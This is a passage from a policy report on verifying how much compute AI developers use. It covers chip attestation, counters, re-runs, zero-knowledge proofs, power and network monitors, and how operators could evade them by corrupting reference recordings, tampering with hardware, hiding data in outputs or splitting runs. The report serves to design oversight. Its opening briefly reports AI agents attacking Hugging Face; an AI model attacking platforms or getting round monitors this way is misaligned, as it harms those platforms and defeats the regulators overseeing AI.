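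A 2026 investigation gives some evidence of what such audits might cost. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated how a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI systems to analyse the evidence. If each two-weekly disclosure cost that much to check, half a year of checks would cost $5.2 million, or 0.06% of what Anthropic spent on compute. A company's complete log would be far larger than METR's set of transcripts, but the auditor could read a sample.

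The same investigation showed two problems with relying on AI for an audit. METR's team was unsure whether the AI's findings were true. It also had to ask OpenAI, the company under investigation, to raise its usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a similar weakness across the field, where outside evaluators often have few resources and a limited view of how companies develop their models.

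### How ready the hardware is

A regulator could rely less on the company's log if the hardware itself could produce evidence. In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware-level AI governance mechanisms as "currently deployable", "near-term", in need of research and development (R&D), or "speculative". The table gives the ratings most relevant to proving a compute total.

| Mechanism | Rating, April 2026 | Main limitation |
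|---|---|---|
| Providers' billing records | Currently deployable | Cover one provider's hardware |
| Inspection of data centres | Currently deployable | Takes a lot of labour and isn't continuous |
| Attestation with commercial hardware | Near-term | Limited protection against the machine's owner |
| Registry of advanced chips | Near-term | Depends on a few manufacturers making all the chips |
| Attestation of what a workload did | Requires R&D | Works for single chips more readily than for clusters |
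| Counter for operations on the chip | Requires R&D | No functional prototype |
| Proof of training | Requires R&D | Protocols still at an early stage |

Ansari took the more cautious view when sources disagreed. Some of the ratings are out of date, because researchers have since reported working proofs for small parts of training, though for nothing close to a complete frontier run.

A good rating also doesn't mean a mechanism works against a dishonest operator. In *Beyond Training*, a similar study of inference published in September, Ansari found that 15 of 20 mechanisms used technology already in commercial production, but none was adequate against a state-level operator.

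### How a chip attests to its software

Attestation lets an outsider check a chip's identity and software without trusting the person who sends the report. In outline, it takes five steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and publishes a certificate that outsiders can use to check the chip's signatures.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, comes from the manufacturer. It also computes a hash of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the original.
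3. The outsider sends the chip a random number it has never received before. This prevents the operator from reusing an old report.
4. The chip signs the random number and the hashes with its secret key.
5. The outsider checks the signature against the certificate, compares the hashes with those of approved software, and makes sure the manufacturer hasn't cancelled the key.

The Nvidia H100 already has most of the features needed to prove a compute total to an outsider. Ansari describes three of them: keys fused into the chip during manufacture, a start-up process that accepts only signed firmware, and reports that a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the server's main processor can verify.

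If all the checks succeed, the outsider knows that a genuine H100 was running approved firmware when it responded. The report doesn't show how many operations the chip performed last month or whether there are another 5,000 chips in the next building.

### From one chip to a total

For attestation to yield a compute total, each chip would need a counter that the operator can't reset or restore to an earlier value. The chip would include the count in its signed report. The regulator would take each chip's count from these reports at the start and end of the period, subtract the first from the second, and add up the differences for all the chips.

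Ansari compares three ways to build such a counter. The cheapest is to adapt the H100's existing performance counters, which already track operations. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a dishonest operator, because Nvidia designed those counters to help programmers find faults and software can reach them through the firmware.

A second design distributes small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that falls as the chip works. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari suspects the blocks would have to be larger, because the design leaves out much of the protection that bank cards and payment terminals have against physical attack. The blocks could also stop a chip, so they might be used to suspend a run.

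The third design, the "guarantee processor" of *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), is a separate processor that sits with the accelerator in a tamper-resistant enclosure and monitors all instructions and data entering or leaving the accelerator. It could count operations across several accelerators without counting any twice. Nobody has published how much it would slow the accelerator down, and its designers expected that strong physical security could take several years to achieve. Ansari recommends adapted counters for domestic rules with cooperative providers, and enclosed processors for treaties.

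*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also suggests that hardware could provide verifiable reports of compute use while preserving privacy. One advantage of a counter is that a company could prove its compute total without showing anyone its code.

Even perfect counters would be of little use without a complete list of chips. Suppose a company attests to 40,000 H100s but leaves out another 5,000. At 40% utilisation, the missing chips could perform 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, six times the EU's threshold. A regulator would have to check the reports against a registry based on manufacturers' sales. Fewer than two dozen factories made chips of this class in 2023, according to Ansari, so a registry is more practical than it would be for most electronics. The regulator would also have to investigate every chip that stopped reporting, because it might be broken,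 sold or running somewhere else.

### The cost of confidential computing

Companies that sell attestation today mostly sell it as part of confidential computing, in which a TEE keeps a customer's data and code hidden from the cloud provider. The hardware encrypts data before it leaves the protected chip, which takes time.

On one GPU the delay is usually small. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues at Phala Network, a confidential-computing company, measured the overhead for language-model inference on Nvidia's H100. It was below 7% for most typical requests and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Nearly all of it came from moving data between the main processor and the GPU.

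Training on several protected GPUs can be far slower, because the GPUs constantly exchange results and have to encrypt every exchange. Researchers at the University of Southern California reported in 2025 that with four protected GPUs, a training step took eight times as long on average, and up to 41.6 times for some models. At the average slowdown, a 90-day run would take almost two years.

Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt traffic between GPUs in dedicated hardware, which should reduce this overhead considerably. Ansari's statement that confidential computing doesn't yet support work across several GPUs comes from an earlier source and describes the previous generation of chips. But a frontier training run also has to send data among thousands of servers, so neither experiment is a reliable guide to the overhead at that scale.

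Cloud products have also grown from small to large. Microsoft Azure put confidential virtual machines with a single H100 on general sale in September 2024. A machine of this size is suitable for proving that a company ran a particular safety test on a finished model, but is much too small to train a frontier model.

These overheads come mainly from keeping the workload secret from the provider. A signed counter reading wouldn't in principle require the chip to encrypt its traffic. A company that trusted its provider, or owned the data centre, could therefore prove its total with less overhead than one that also wanted confidentiality.

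### Attacks by the owner

Confidential computing is designed to protect against a provider that runs malicious software on the server, but generally not against someone who takes the server apart. This is reasonable for a cloud customer, because a large provider would lose its business if customers caught it physically tampering with servers. It is a poor fit for a regulator checking an AI company that runs its own data centre, because the company owns the machines and has a reason to tamper with them.

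In October 2025, academic researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from recent Intel and AMD server processors. Nvidia's confidential computing depends on those processors, and the researchers showed that the stolen keys could also make unprotected GPU work look protected. Manufacturers can cancel a stolen key only if they learn of the theft, and an operator that attacked its own machines would have no reason to tell them.

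Ansari expects commercial firms to look mainly for flaws in software, better-resourced groups to try selected physical attacks, and states to be able to open and alter chips in specialised laboratories. Even a state would find it impractical to alter thousands of chips one at a time, so it would do better to introduce a hidden flaw during design or manufacturing, which would affect every chip in the series.

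Inspectors can exploit the difficulty of altering many chips. To understate its total by 10%, a company might have to falsify the counters on 4,000 of its 40,000 chips. If inspectors picked 50 chips at random and could always recognise tampering, they would find at least one altered chip 99.5% of the time. The regulator would need the right to remove chips for examination, and the company would lose the use of those chips while they were examined.

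### When isolation removes the provider's readings

Confidential computing can also make it harder for an honest provider to monitor its customers. In the H100's normal confidential mode, Nvidia switches off the performance counters because they could reveal what the customer is doing. The software that controls the GPU runs inside the customer's protected machine, so the provider can get readings such as processor activity and memory use only from the customer. A provider would lose most of the nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses to recognise training.

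As on bare metal, the provider would have only billing, power and network data, and would again have to guess the utilisation. Providers using current products therefore couldn't comply with a law that required them both to offer full isolation and to report counter readings.

One solution is to put the measurement inside the protected area. The customer and the regulator would agree on a small program that reads the counters and sends out a total, and the chip would include the program's hash in its attestation report. The customer could read the code to check that it reveals nothing else, and the regulator could use the hash to confirm that the customer hadn't replaced the program.

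Reporting one total every two weeks would give a competitor very little information, but reporting several readings a second could reveal how the customer trains its models. The program would need access to the counters that Nvidia currently disables, so Nvidia would have to cooperate.

Power readings create a similar conflict. TEE designers regard it as a weakness that an attacker can learn about protected data by measuring a chip's electricity use. A chip that hid its work from such an attacker would also hide it from an inspector using Kimpson's method.

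### Re-running part of the training

A regulator could avoid relying on special hardware by repeating some of the developer's work. In a method called proof of learning, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and records the data used between them. The regulator picks some of these intervals, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the result with the saved checkpoint.

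In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a version for regulators, which Ansari summarises. Firmware on each chip would occasionally take a snapshot of the weights in its memory and store a hash of it. Inspectors would later read the hashes from a random sample of chips. For each hash, the company would have to produce a "training transcript", a record of the run that accounts for the snapshot. The inspectors would then check parts of the transcript by re-running them.

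The sample can be small if the hidden run is large. Suppose a company has a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a training run. If inspectors examine 300 chips at random, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 10,000. If the hidden run used only 1,000 chips, they would need to examine about 3,000 for the same chance. This calculation assumes that the inspectors know about all million chips and that the company can't alter the stored hashes, so Shavit's scheme also needs a chip registry and secure firmware.

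Re-running part of a transcript is affordable. If a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $350 million, as estimated earlier, repeating 1% of it would cost $3.5 million. If the run had 1,000 intervals and the company had falsified 100 of them, checking ten at random would catch at least one false interval about 65% of the time. Checking 30 would raise this to 96% and cost $10.5 million.

A company could still understate its compute by pretending the run began later than it did. It could train a model for two months, present the result as the starting point, and hand over an accurate transcript of the third month. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a defence as part of a method called proof of training data. The company commits in advance to the random number that determines the model's initial weights. The verifier can then generate these weights and confirm that the transcript starts with an untrained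 model.

The same three researchers found a way to check the data that takes less compute than repeating the training. For a short time after training on a piece of text, a model predicts that text unusually well. A verifier can therefore test the checkpoints on the declared data and often tell whether the developer used it at that point in the run. In experiments with small language models, the method caught a range of attempts at cheating. It detects small amounts of additional data less reliably. This would be a serious weakness if the regulator wanted to find one forbidden document, but a little extra data hardly changes a compute total.

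These methods face several obstacles at the frontier. Two runs of the same training code can give slightly different weights, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. The verifier therefore has to accept small differences, which leaves some room for cheating. Researchers have found ways to remove this variation, but a developer would have to adopt them before the run started. In reinforcement learning, the verifier would also have to repeat some of the inference that produced the model's attempts.

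Confidentiality is another problem, because whoever repeats the training needs the code, the data and the weights. Shavit suggested that the two sides agree on a neutral cluster that both trust. This could work for a company and its own government, but two rival governments would have trouble finding chips that neither suspected the other of altering. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system for such cases that doesn't require either side to trust any digital chip. The two sides would repeat the work redundantly and cross-check the results, and would switch to zero-knowledge proofs if these became practical.

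*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that a model's total training compute, or a company's split between training and inference, gives too little information to catch covert AI development, so a verification system should instead collect evidence about each workload. This is persuasive for a treaty that forbids certain kinds of training, but less so for a law such as the EU AI Act, where the total itself triggers legal duties.

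### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let a company show that it had carried out a particular computation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the company to one set of weights. It then writes every step of the computation as equations and produces a proof that it knows values that satisfy all of them. Anyone can check the proof, usually in seconds, and needs to trust only the mathematics and the software.

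Producing the proof takes an enormous amount of computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects the computational overheads that several research teams reported. The teams' systems differ in hardware and security, so the table shows only the rough scale.

| System | What the proof covers | Largest model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself |
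| VFT | One fine-tuning step | Not reported | 17–31 seconds on two to four GPUs |
| zkLLM | Processing a prompt of 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds |
| VeriDP | One example in privacy-protecting training | 11.2 million | 0.3–8.5 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | Main operations in testing a finished model on the auditor's text | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

The proofs take a lot of computation partly because AI chips are built for arithmetic with short, approximate numbers, while the proofs need exact arithmetic, often with much longer numbers. The proof also has to account for every intermediate result. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion parameters, the software allocated about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. It could run on a GPU with 80 gigabytes only because it handled the model one layer at a time. In their own tests, Xia and colleagues found that a fine-tuning step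 for a model with 13 billion parameters fit on an 80-gigabyte GPU but not on a 40-gigabyte one.

If proving pre-training also took 1,000 times as long as the training, a complete proof for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 70 billion H100-hours and cost $350 billion. The real figure could be higher, because VeriLoRA covers only low-rank adaptation (LoRA), whereas pre-training changes all the weights at every step.

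The company could instead prove a few steps that the regulator picked at random after the run. Proving one step in 100,000 would add only 1% to the cost. But a run with 500,000 steps would then have just five proofs, and if the company had falsified a tenth of the steps, the chance of catching a falsified step would be 41%. Re-running the same number of steps would cost far less, so zero-knowledge proofs make sense mainly where the company refuses to let anyone see its code and weights.

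zkLLMPoT proves that a finished model reaches a claimed score on text that an auditor chose. The work needed to produce the proof doesn't depend on how long training lasted, so the method looks more practical for a large model. But models trained with very different amounts of compute can reach the same score, so this kind of proof can't establish a compute total.

Proofs of inference have advanced further. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that proves which model generated a reply. Anthropic and its partners tested it on a model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. The proof needed 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference. Anthropic warns that its published method, its formally checked version and the software people run may differ, so a mathematically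 sound method could still have a flaw in practice.

FlashProve could help an auditor check the inference entries in a company's log. One H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second, so a company serving a trillion tokens a day would need roughly 105,000 H100s to prove them all. Proving a random 0.1% would take about 105 H100s. The company would have to commit to its full list of replies before the auditor chose the sample. Otherwise, it could prepare genuine proofs for a few replies and invent the rest.

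## Sensors and network monitors that do not rely on the operator

Re-runs and cryptographic proofs can check the work that a company declares. To find undeclared work, a regulator needs measurements of what the chips were doing, but on the company's own machines, the company's software collects them. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that this software could invent the measurements, or replay ones recorded during permitted work while a hidden job runs. A better workload classifier would not help, because the data it received would be false.

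A regulator can avoid this problem with its own sensor, such as a current probe clamped around the cables that supply a GPU. The operator can change the probe's reading only by changing how the chip draws electricity, which normally means changing the work. The probe provides one very detailed signal instead of the variety of built-in readings. Using that signal alone, Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on AI models it had not seen before.

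The regulator still has to trust that nobody has tampered with the probe or its data link, and that no significant current reaches the chip by another route. Inspectors also need access to the building, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the inspectors would probably have to monitor the site continuously.

### Watching one GPU for 23.4 hours

A classifier that learns from examples of training may miss training that is disguised in a way those examples don't cover. Kimpson tried the opposite approach in November 2026. The operator declares what kinds of work a GPU will do, the verifier records the GPU's electrical current during each kind, and a monitor raises an alarm whenever the current differs from those recordings.

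Kimpson used a single GPU, an Nvidia H200 NVL, and a language model with 168 million parameters. The probe took about 200,000 readings a second and recorded 23.4 hours of idle time, inference, training and non-AI work. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the recording into five-second windows and calculate 25 features for each, none of which depends on the overall strength of the current.
2. Fit a model to windows of declared work only: reading prompts, generating text and idling. The model scores each new window by how unusual it looks.
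3. Set a threshold that 5% of the windows in a separate recording of declared work exceed.
4. Check a new window every second, and raise an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

The model flagged at least 99.9% of windows of prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes, between periods of declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work.

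The GPU was idle for 8.35 of those 8.8 hours, so the monitor was tested on less than half an hour of declared inference. It raised no alarms in that time, but the true rate could still be as high as 6.3 an hour. Kimpson did not tune the disguises against the detector or test the mixture of LoRA and inference that earlier classifiers found hardest to detect.

An alarm shows only that the GPU did something undeclared. The alarm was on 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work, and the monitor also flagged a training run that discarded every update to the model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to questions before anyone alleges a violation.

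### When the reference recording is wrong

To make its reference, the verifier has to record the declared work on the operator's chips, which gives the operator a chance to interfere. Leaving a kind of work out of the reference is relatively harmless because the mistake is obvious. When Kimpson left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time.

A corrupt recording is more dangerous because nothing looks wrong. Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows that set the threshold, equivalent to 90 seconds of training in about half an hour. This raised the threshold enough that the monitor missed all the training in one run where training and inference shared the GPU, and it caused no extra alarms on declared work. The monitor also missed all of a full fine-tuning run when training made up 7% of the windows used to fit the monitor's model.

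Verifiers can test the monitor by running known training, but if they use only ordinary training, they could wrongly conclude that the monitor works. After the 90-second corruption, it still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, which looks less like inference than the hidden run did.

Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the reference recording and spread it over several sessions, since a monitor using a reference from one session flagged 29% of text generation from other days. Witnessing is difficult because inspectors must be sure that the GPU is not training during the recording, which is what the monitor is meant to determine. They could perhaps load the declared software themselves.

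### From one GPU to 10,000

One alarm in 8.8 hours is about 2.7 alarms a day. If each of 10,000 GPUs independently raised alarms at that rate, inspectors would receive about 27,000 a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take around 570 people working eight-hour shifts. The rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single alarm. If alarms occur at random, the 95% confidence interval for the daily total is about 700 to 150,000.

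Inspectors could reduce the number of false alarms by looking for alarms on many GPUs at once. If each false alarm lasts ten seconds, about three GPUs in a cluster of 10,000 would be giving one at any moment, and 20 at once would almost never happen by chance. A hidden run on 1,000 GPUs should set off hundreds of alarms. Inspectors could therefore ignore isolated alarms, though they would then miss small jobs. That may be acceptable for a rule about frontier training, but not for a ban on fine-tuning a dangerous model.

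This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, which is doubtful because a software update or a change in temperature could affect the whole cluster. Kimpson's model flagged 0.1% of idle windows one day and 9% the next. If 10,000 idle GPUs all shifted this way, about 900 would have a flagged window at any moment, which would look much like a large hidden run.

A regulator could instead measure the power of the whole facility, as Kimpson and colleagues propose. The synchronised steps of a training run make the GPUs' power draw rise and fall together, about once a second. This signal grows in proportion to the number of GPUs, while independent fluctuations partly cancel and grow only with the square root of that number. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore 100 times higher with 10,000 GPUs than with one.

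Kimpson and colleagues' method tracks this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down, and accumulates evidence from successive five-minute windows. The meter needs to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. In 2,000 simulated days of permitted work, the method raised three false alarms. A regulator that restarted the test every day would therefore get about one false alarm per facility every two years. The method caught 87% of training runs that used the most effective disguise within a day, and watching for longer would not have caught most of the rest.

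These results come entirely from simulated data. The main training run normally accounted for 90% of the simulated AI workload's peak power, and the lowest share tested was 20%, so a hidden run on 1,000 of 10,000 GPUs would fall outside the tested range. A real facility might also have other loads with a similar rhythm, such as inference on large batches of documents. An operator could smooth the power draw with energy storage. The regulator would then need a meter on the storage system or between it and the chips.

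### How much hidden work a power meter can rule out

Some facilities may be allowed to do a limited amount of training. Detecting the rhythm of training would then prove little, and the regulator would need to know how much computation took place. In a separate study, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work a total energy reading could leave room for:

hidden operations ≤ [declared operations × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) + uncertainty in overhead energy] ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

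An operator could do the declared work as efficiently as possible and use the saved energy for hidden work. The total energy use would not reveal this, because honest work could have used just as much. Since the energy of a 16-bit operation can vary by a factor of about two, the operator could hide almost as many operations as it declared, even if the regulator knew the overhead exactly, provided the chips had time to perform them.

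Measurements on Nvidia A100s put the worst-case limit on hidden work at 116% of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. A deliberately chosen schedule hid at least 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% when the verifier had much more information and could re-run the declared work under the same observed operating conditions.

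If the 5.9% figure applied to a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the hidden work could reach 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, well above the American threshold of 10²⁶. A power meter is therefore much better suited to detecting undeclared training than to enforcing a precise limit on compute.

### Recording what enters and leaves a cluster

A hidden training run is much less useful if the operator cannot get the results out of the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Naci Cankaya and colleagues, June 2026) uses this idea, proposing a "Secure Gateway Device" on every data link between a cluster and the outside world. In the main design, the device sits just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming internet traffic. The cluster must have no other connection to the outside.

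The device does three things to outgoing traffic:

1. It overwrites any technical fields that the operator could use to hide a message, such as port numbers. The operator and the regulator generate the replacement values jointly, so neither can choose them.
2. It releases the data on a fixed schedule, so the operator cannot encode a message in the timing.
3. It calculates a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the regulator. The operator stores the contents.

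The device also hashes incoming data. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the regulator receives, so the operator can check that no confidential data leaks. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls.

Later, the regulator picks some of the hashes and asks the operator for the original data. The operator sends the data to a secure facility, which repeats the declared computation and checks that the output has the same hash. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a similar facility that would disclose its findings only in a format agreed in advance. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic the cluster handled.

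Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator with 100,000 GPUs serving customers at 200 million tokens a second would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. They put the drives at less than 1% of the data centre's cost, and more efficient storage could reduce this greatly. A demonstration device would cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus a smaller sum for parts. These estimates exclude the secure facility and the guards or sensors needed to ensure that nothing bypasses the device.

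The operator could still hide information in the AI's answers, because the checker has to allow for small differences between the original run and the re-run. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that makes inference exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage.

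The device also cannot stop hidden computation inside the cluster, and it has no effect on a cluster the regulator does not know about. Such a cluster is hard to find from outside. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, which does not distinguish it from other large electricity users. The heavy traffic between its chips stays inside the building, and an operator that generated its own electricity would not appear in a utility's records.

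### Testing hardware that nobody trusts

An inspector can learn something even when both the server and the GPU may be giving false reports. In February 2026, Saleh K. Monfared and colleagues studied four ways to do this by giving the GPU a task and measuring how long it takes to answer:

- a search puzzle that keeps many processor cores and much of the memory busy;
- a chain of calculations that the GPU must do one after another, so that extra cores do not speed it up;
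- large matrix multiplications, the main kind of arithmetic in AI;
- a test of whether certain data is in the GPU's own memory, since fetching it from elsewhere takes longer.

Each task includes a new random number, so the operator cannot prepare the answer in advance. A GPU that is secretly training a model should respond more slowly or have too little free memory. The inspector repeats the timing tests at random intervals and compares the average response time with a limit.

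Monfared and colleagues call the results heuristic indicators rather than proofs. A slow answer suggests that the GPU is busy but doesn't show what the GPU is running. The tests also use electricity and take processing time away from legitimate work. An operator might pause a hidden job during a test, but the job would lose a lot of computing time if tests were frequent and unpredictable. The method seems best suited to chips that a company has declared idle, because testing them doesn't interrupt legitimate work.

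### Combining independent layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared work took place as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did nothing else, and that no hidden data centres exist. The paper proposes six layers of evidence, and each should eventually be able to cover all four tasks.

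| Layer | What it contributes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The most detailed evidence of what the chip did | Unsolved security problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps between chips | Data to compare with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and similar sensors, with partial re-runs | A check that declared work accounts for all the activity | Probably needs a separate, trusted cluster |
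| Whistleblower programmes | Reports of any violation, including hidden sites | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Some people may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the operator's cooperation | Other countries may be unable to check it |

Suppose a power meter shows that a cluster was busy all month, but re-runs account for only 80% of that activity. Network records might show whether the other 20% produced anything that left the building, and inspectors could ask the engineers on duty about it. An operator with something to hide would then need a false explanation consistent with all this evidence.

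Monitoring layers add the most when they fail for different reasons. Three layers that each had a 70% chance of catching a violation would together catch it 97% of the time if their failures were independent, but only 70% of the time if they always failed together. Network taps and power sensors may depend on the same trusted cluster for analysis, so an operator that compromised the cluster could defeat both. A whistleblower programme would probably add more to a power meter than a second meter would.

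Drawing on existing research and 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues expect that governments could set up the three personnel-based layers with relatively little preparation. They expect that operators will probably be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

### Who is building the equipment

Probes that measure electrical current are the most advanced of these devices, because researchers can buy them. The studies by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Kimpson and colleagues both used an H200 hosted by Amodo Design, which provides GPUs fitted with measuring instruments for security research. Neither study tested one probe on several GPUs at once. Kimpson and colleagues also plan to study facility-level power meters during real training on many GPUs, but they do not yet have the hardware.

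TamperSec is working on tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators. According to *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, TamperSec took part in a workshop on verification plans initiated by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, along with researchers from the AI Futures Project and MATS. MATS is a research training programme that also supported Kimpson's work. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers attended the *AViD Workshop 2026*, which covered physical sensors and re-running computations.

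Cankaya's team has not built the gateway device. They tested a software simulation that handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Parts that can handle the faster speed already exist, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of similar network taps to record trades. Cankaya and colleagues suggest starting with one server that answers AI requests, one gateway and a second server to check the records.

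## Splitting a run across accounts, providers and countries

A compute provider can measure a customer's usage perfectly and still miss a very large training run if the customer does part of the training elsewhere. Power meters and network gateways have the same limit because each covers a single site. Splitting a run to avoid detection is called structuring, a term from banking, where customers break one large payment into several small ones to avoid a report. Cloud providers have no equivalent of the single agency that receives reports from American banks and can compare them.

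### One run, five providers

Suppose a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 32,500 Nvidia H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation. The developer divides it equally among five providers, so each performs 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and charges about $70 million at $5 per chip-hour. The developer can use all five at once, with a fifth of the chips at each, or rent all 32,500 chips from each provider in turn.

| | All five at once | One after another |
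|---|---|---|
| Hardware at each provider | 6,500 H100s for 90 days | 32,500 H100s for 18 days |
| Peak speed at each provider | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second |
| Total threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP | No provider reports the customer | No provider reports the customer |
| Speed threshold of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | No provider reports the customer | Every provider reports the customer |
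| Shared register of all five totals | Shows 10²⁶ FLOP | Shows 10²⁶ FLOP |

If a customer splits a training run across five providers, all five can have correct records and still have no reason to report the customer under a threshold for total computation. A threshold for computing speed catches the split if the customer uses the providers one after another, because each supplies the full-sized cluster. To also catch a customer who uses all five at once, a regulator could lower the speed threshold to 10¹⁸ operations per second, as one proposed treaty does, but then providers would also report many companies that only serve finished models.

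A register that adds up the five totals works in both cases if the customer uses the same identity everywhere. But it doesn't show that the five parts belong to one model, because a company that trained five separate models of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each would have an identical entry. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs evidence that data moved between the parts.

### Passing a run from one provider to the next

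In sequential splitting, one provider's cluster trains the model for, say, 18 days, then the developer saves a checkpoint and the next provider's cluster continues from it. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) calls this the most straightforward and economical form of structuring, because the training itself hardly changes. The model loses no quality. A ten-terabyte checkpoint takes a little over two hours to send over a 10-gigabit connection, so the four transfers needed to split a 90-day run this way would lengthen it by less than half a percent.

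The practical difficulties are greater. The developer has to find five providers that will each have 32,500 accelerators free, one after another, and test its software on every new cluster. A week's gap between two reservations would delay the run more than all the data transfers combined. Each provider's sales staff would also remember a customer that briefly used such a large cluster.

### Training in several places at once

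Parallel splitting requires the sites to exchange data throughout the run. In standard training, all copies of the model exchange gradients (the calculated directions for changing the weights) at every step, as *Agora* (2026) describes. For a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes per value, each site would have to send about a terabyte per step. That takes 80 seconds on a 100-gigabit-per-second link, while the step itself may take only a few. Ordinary internet connections are far slower, and *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way would take 5,000 years.

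Newer methods avoid most of this traffic. In DiLoCo, which Google researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites then average their changes, which they can compress before sending. The copies drift apart between exchanges, so some of the computation is wasted. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) estimates the loss from less frequent exchanges at around 2–10%, with a much larger loss when a run uses very many copies. With five copies, the loss from the number of copies should be small.

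Breakdowns can cause further delay. *Agora* cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3 405B, or about one every three hours. If every step needs all five sites, a fault at one halts the other four. Recent versions of DiLoCo let the remaining sites continue training.

### How Seferis and Fist would detect the parts

Seferis and Fist first presented their method in 2025. Fist had co-written *Governing Through the Cloud*, and the method relies on that paper's account of what providers can record. It makes five assumptions:

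1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training.
2. They can record each workload's compute, speed, internal bandwidth and traffic with the outside.
3. They know who their customers are.
4. They share key facts about large workloads with one another or with a regulator.
5. Developers want to finish training within about 18 months.

Under the last assumption, Seferis and Fist consider the method successful if an evader would need three years or more, because other developers would have overtaken the model by then. The fourth assumption is the furthest from current practice, and they expect the main obstacle to be political, since the US, the EU and China would have to coordinate.

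The provider first sorts its workloads. It labels a workload "training" if the customer declares it as training, or if it exceeds all three thresholds, for total compute, speed and bandwidth between nodes. A workload that exceeds only one or two is "potentially training". Seferis and Fist suggest a compute threshold of about 10²⁴ FLOP at this stage, a hundredth of the American reporting threshold, because small parts can add up to a large run.

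The method then adds together each customer's suspicious workloads if they ran one after another, or if they ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. Inspectors investigate if a combined total exceeds the legal threshold or the combined speed is too high. In the example above, each part is 20 times the first threshold, and five sequential parts would add up to 10²⁶ FLOP. Five parallel parts would be added together only if they exchanged more than the set amount of data.

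Seferis and Fist argue for the method but have not measured its detection rate. Their best argument is that a customer can add fake activity to a training run but can't remove the computation the run needs, so disguise can't bring a large workload below the thresholds.

The thresholds would also catch many innocent customers. At 40% utilisation, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours and costs $3.5 million. Seferis and Fist would set the speed threshold so that a frontier model took at least three years to train. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, that is about 2,700 H100s, and a company serving a popular model could easily need more. They believe false alarms are tolerable because few companies can afford frontier training, but many more can afford 2,700 accelerators.

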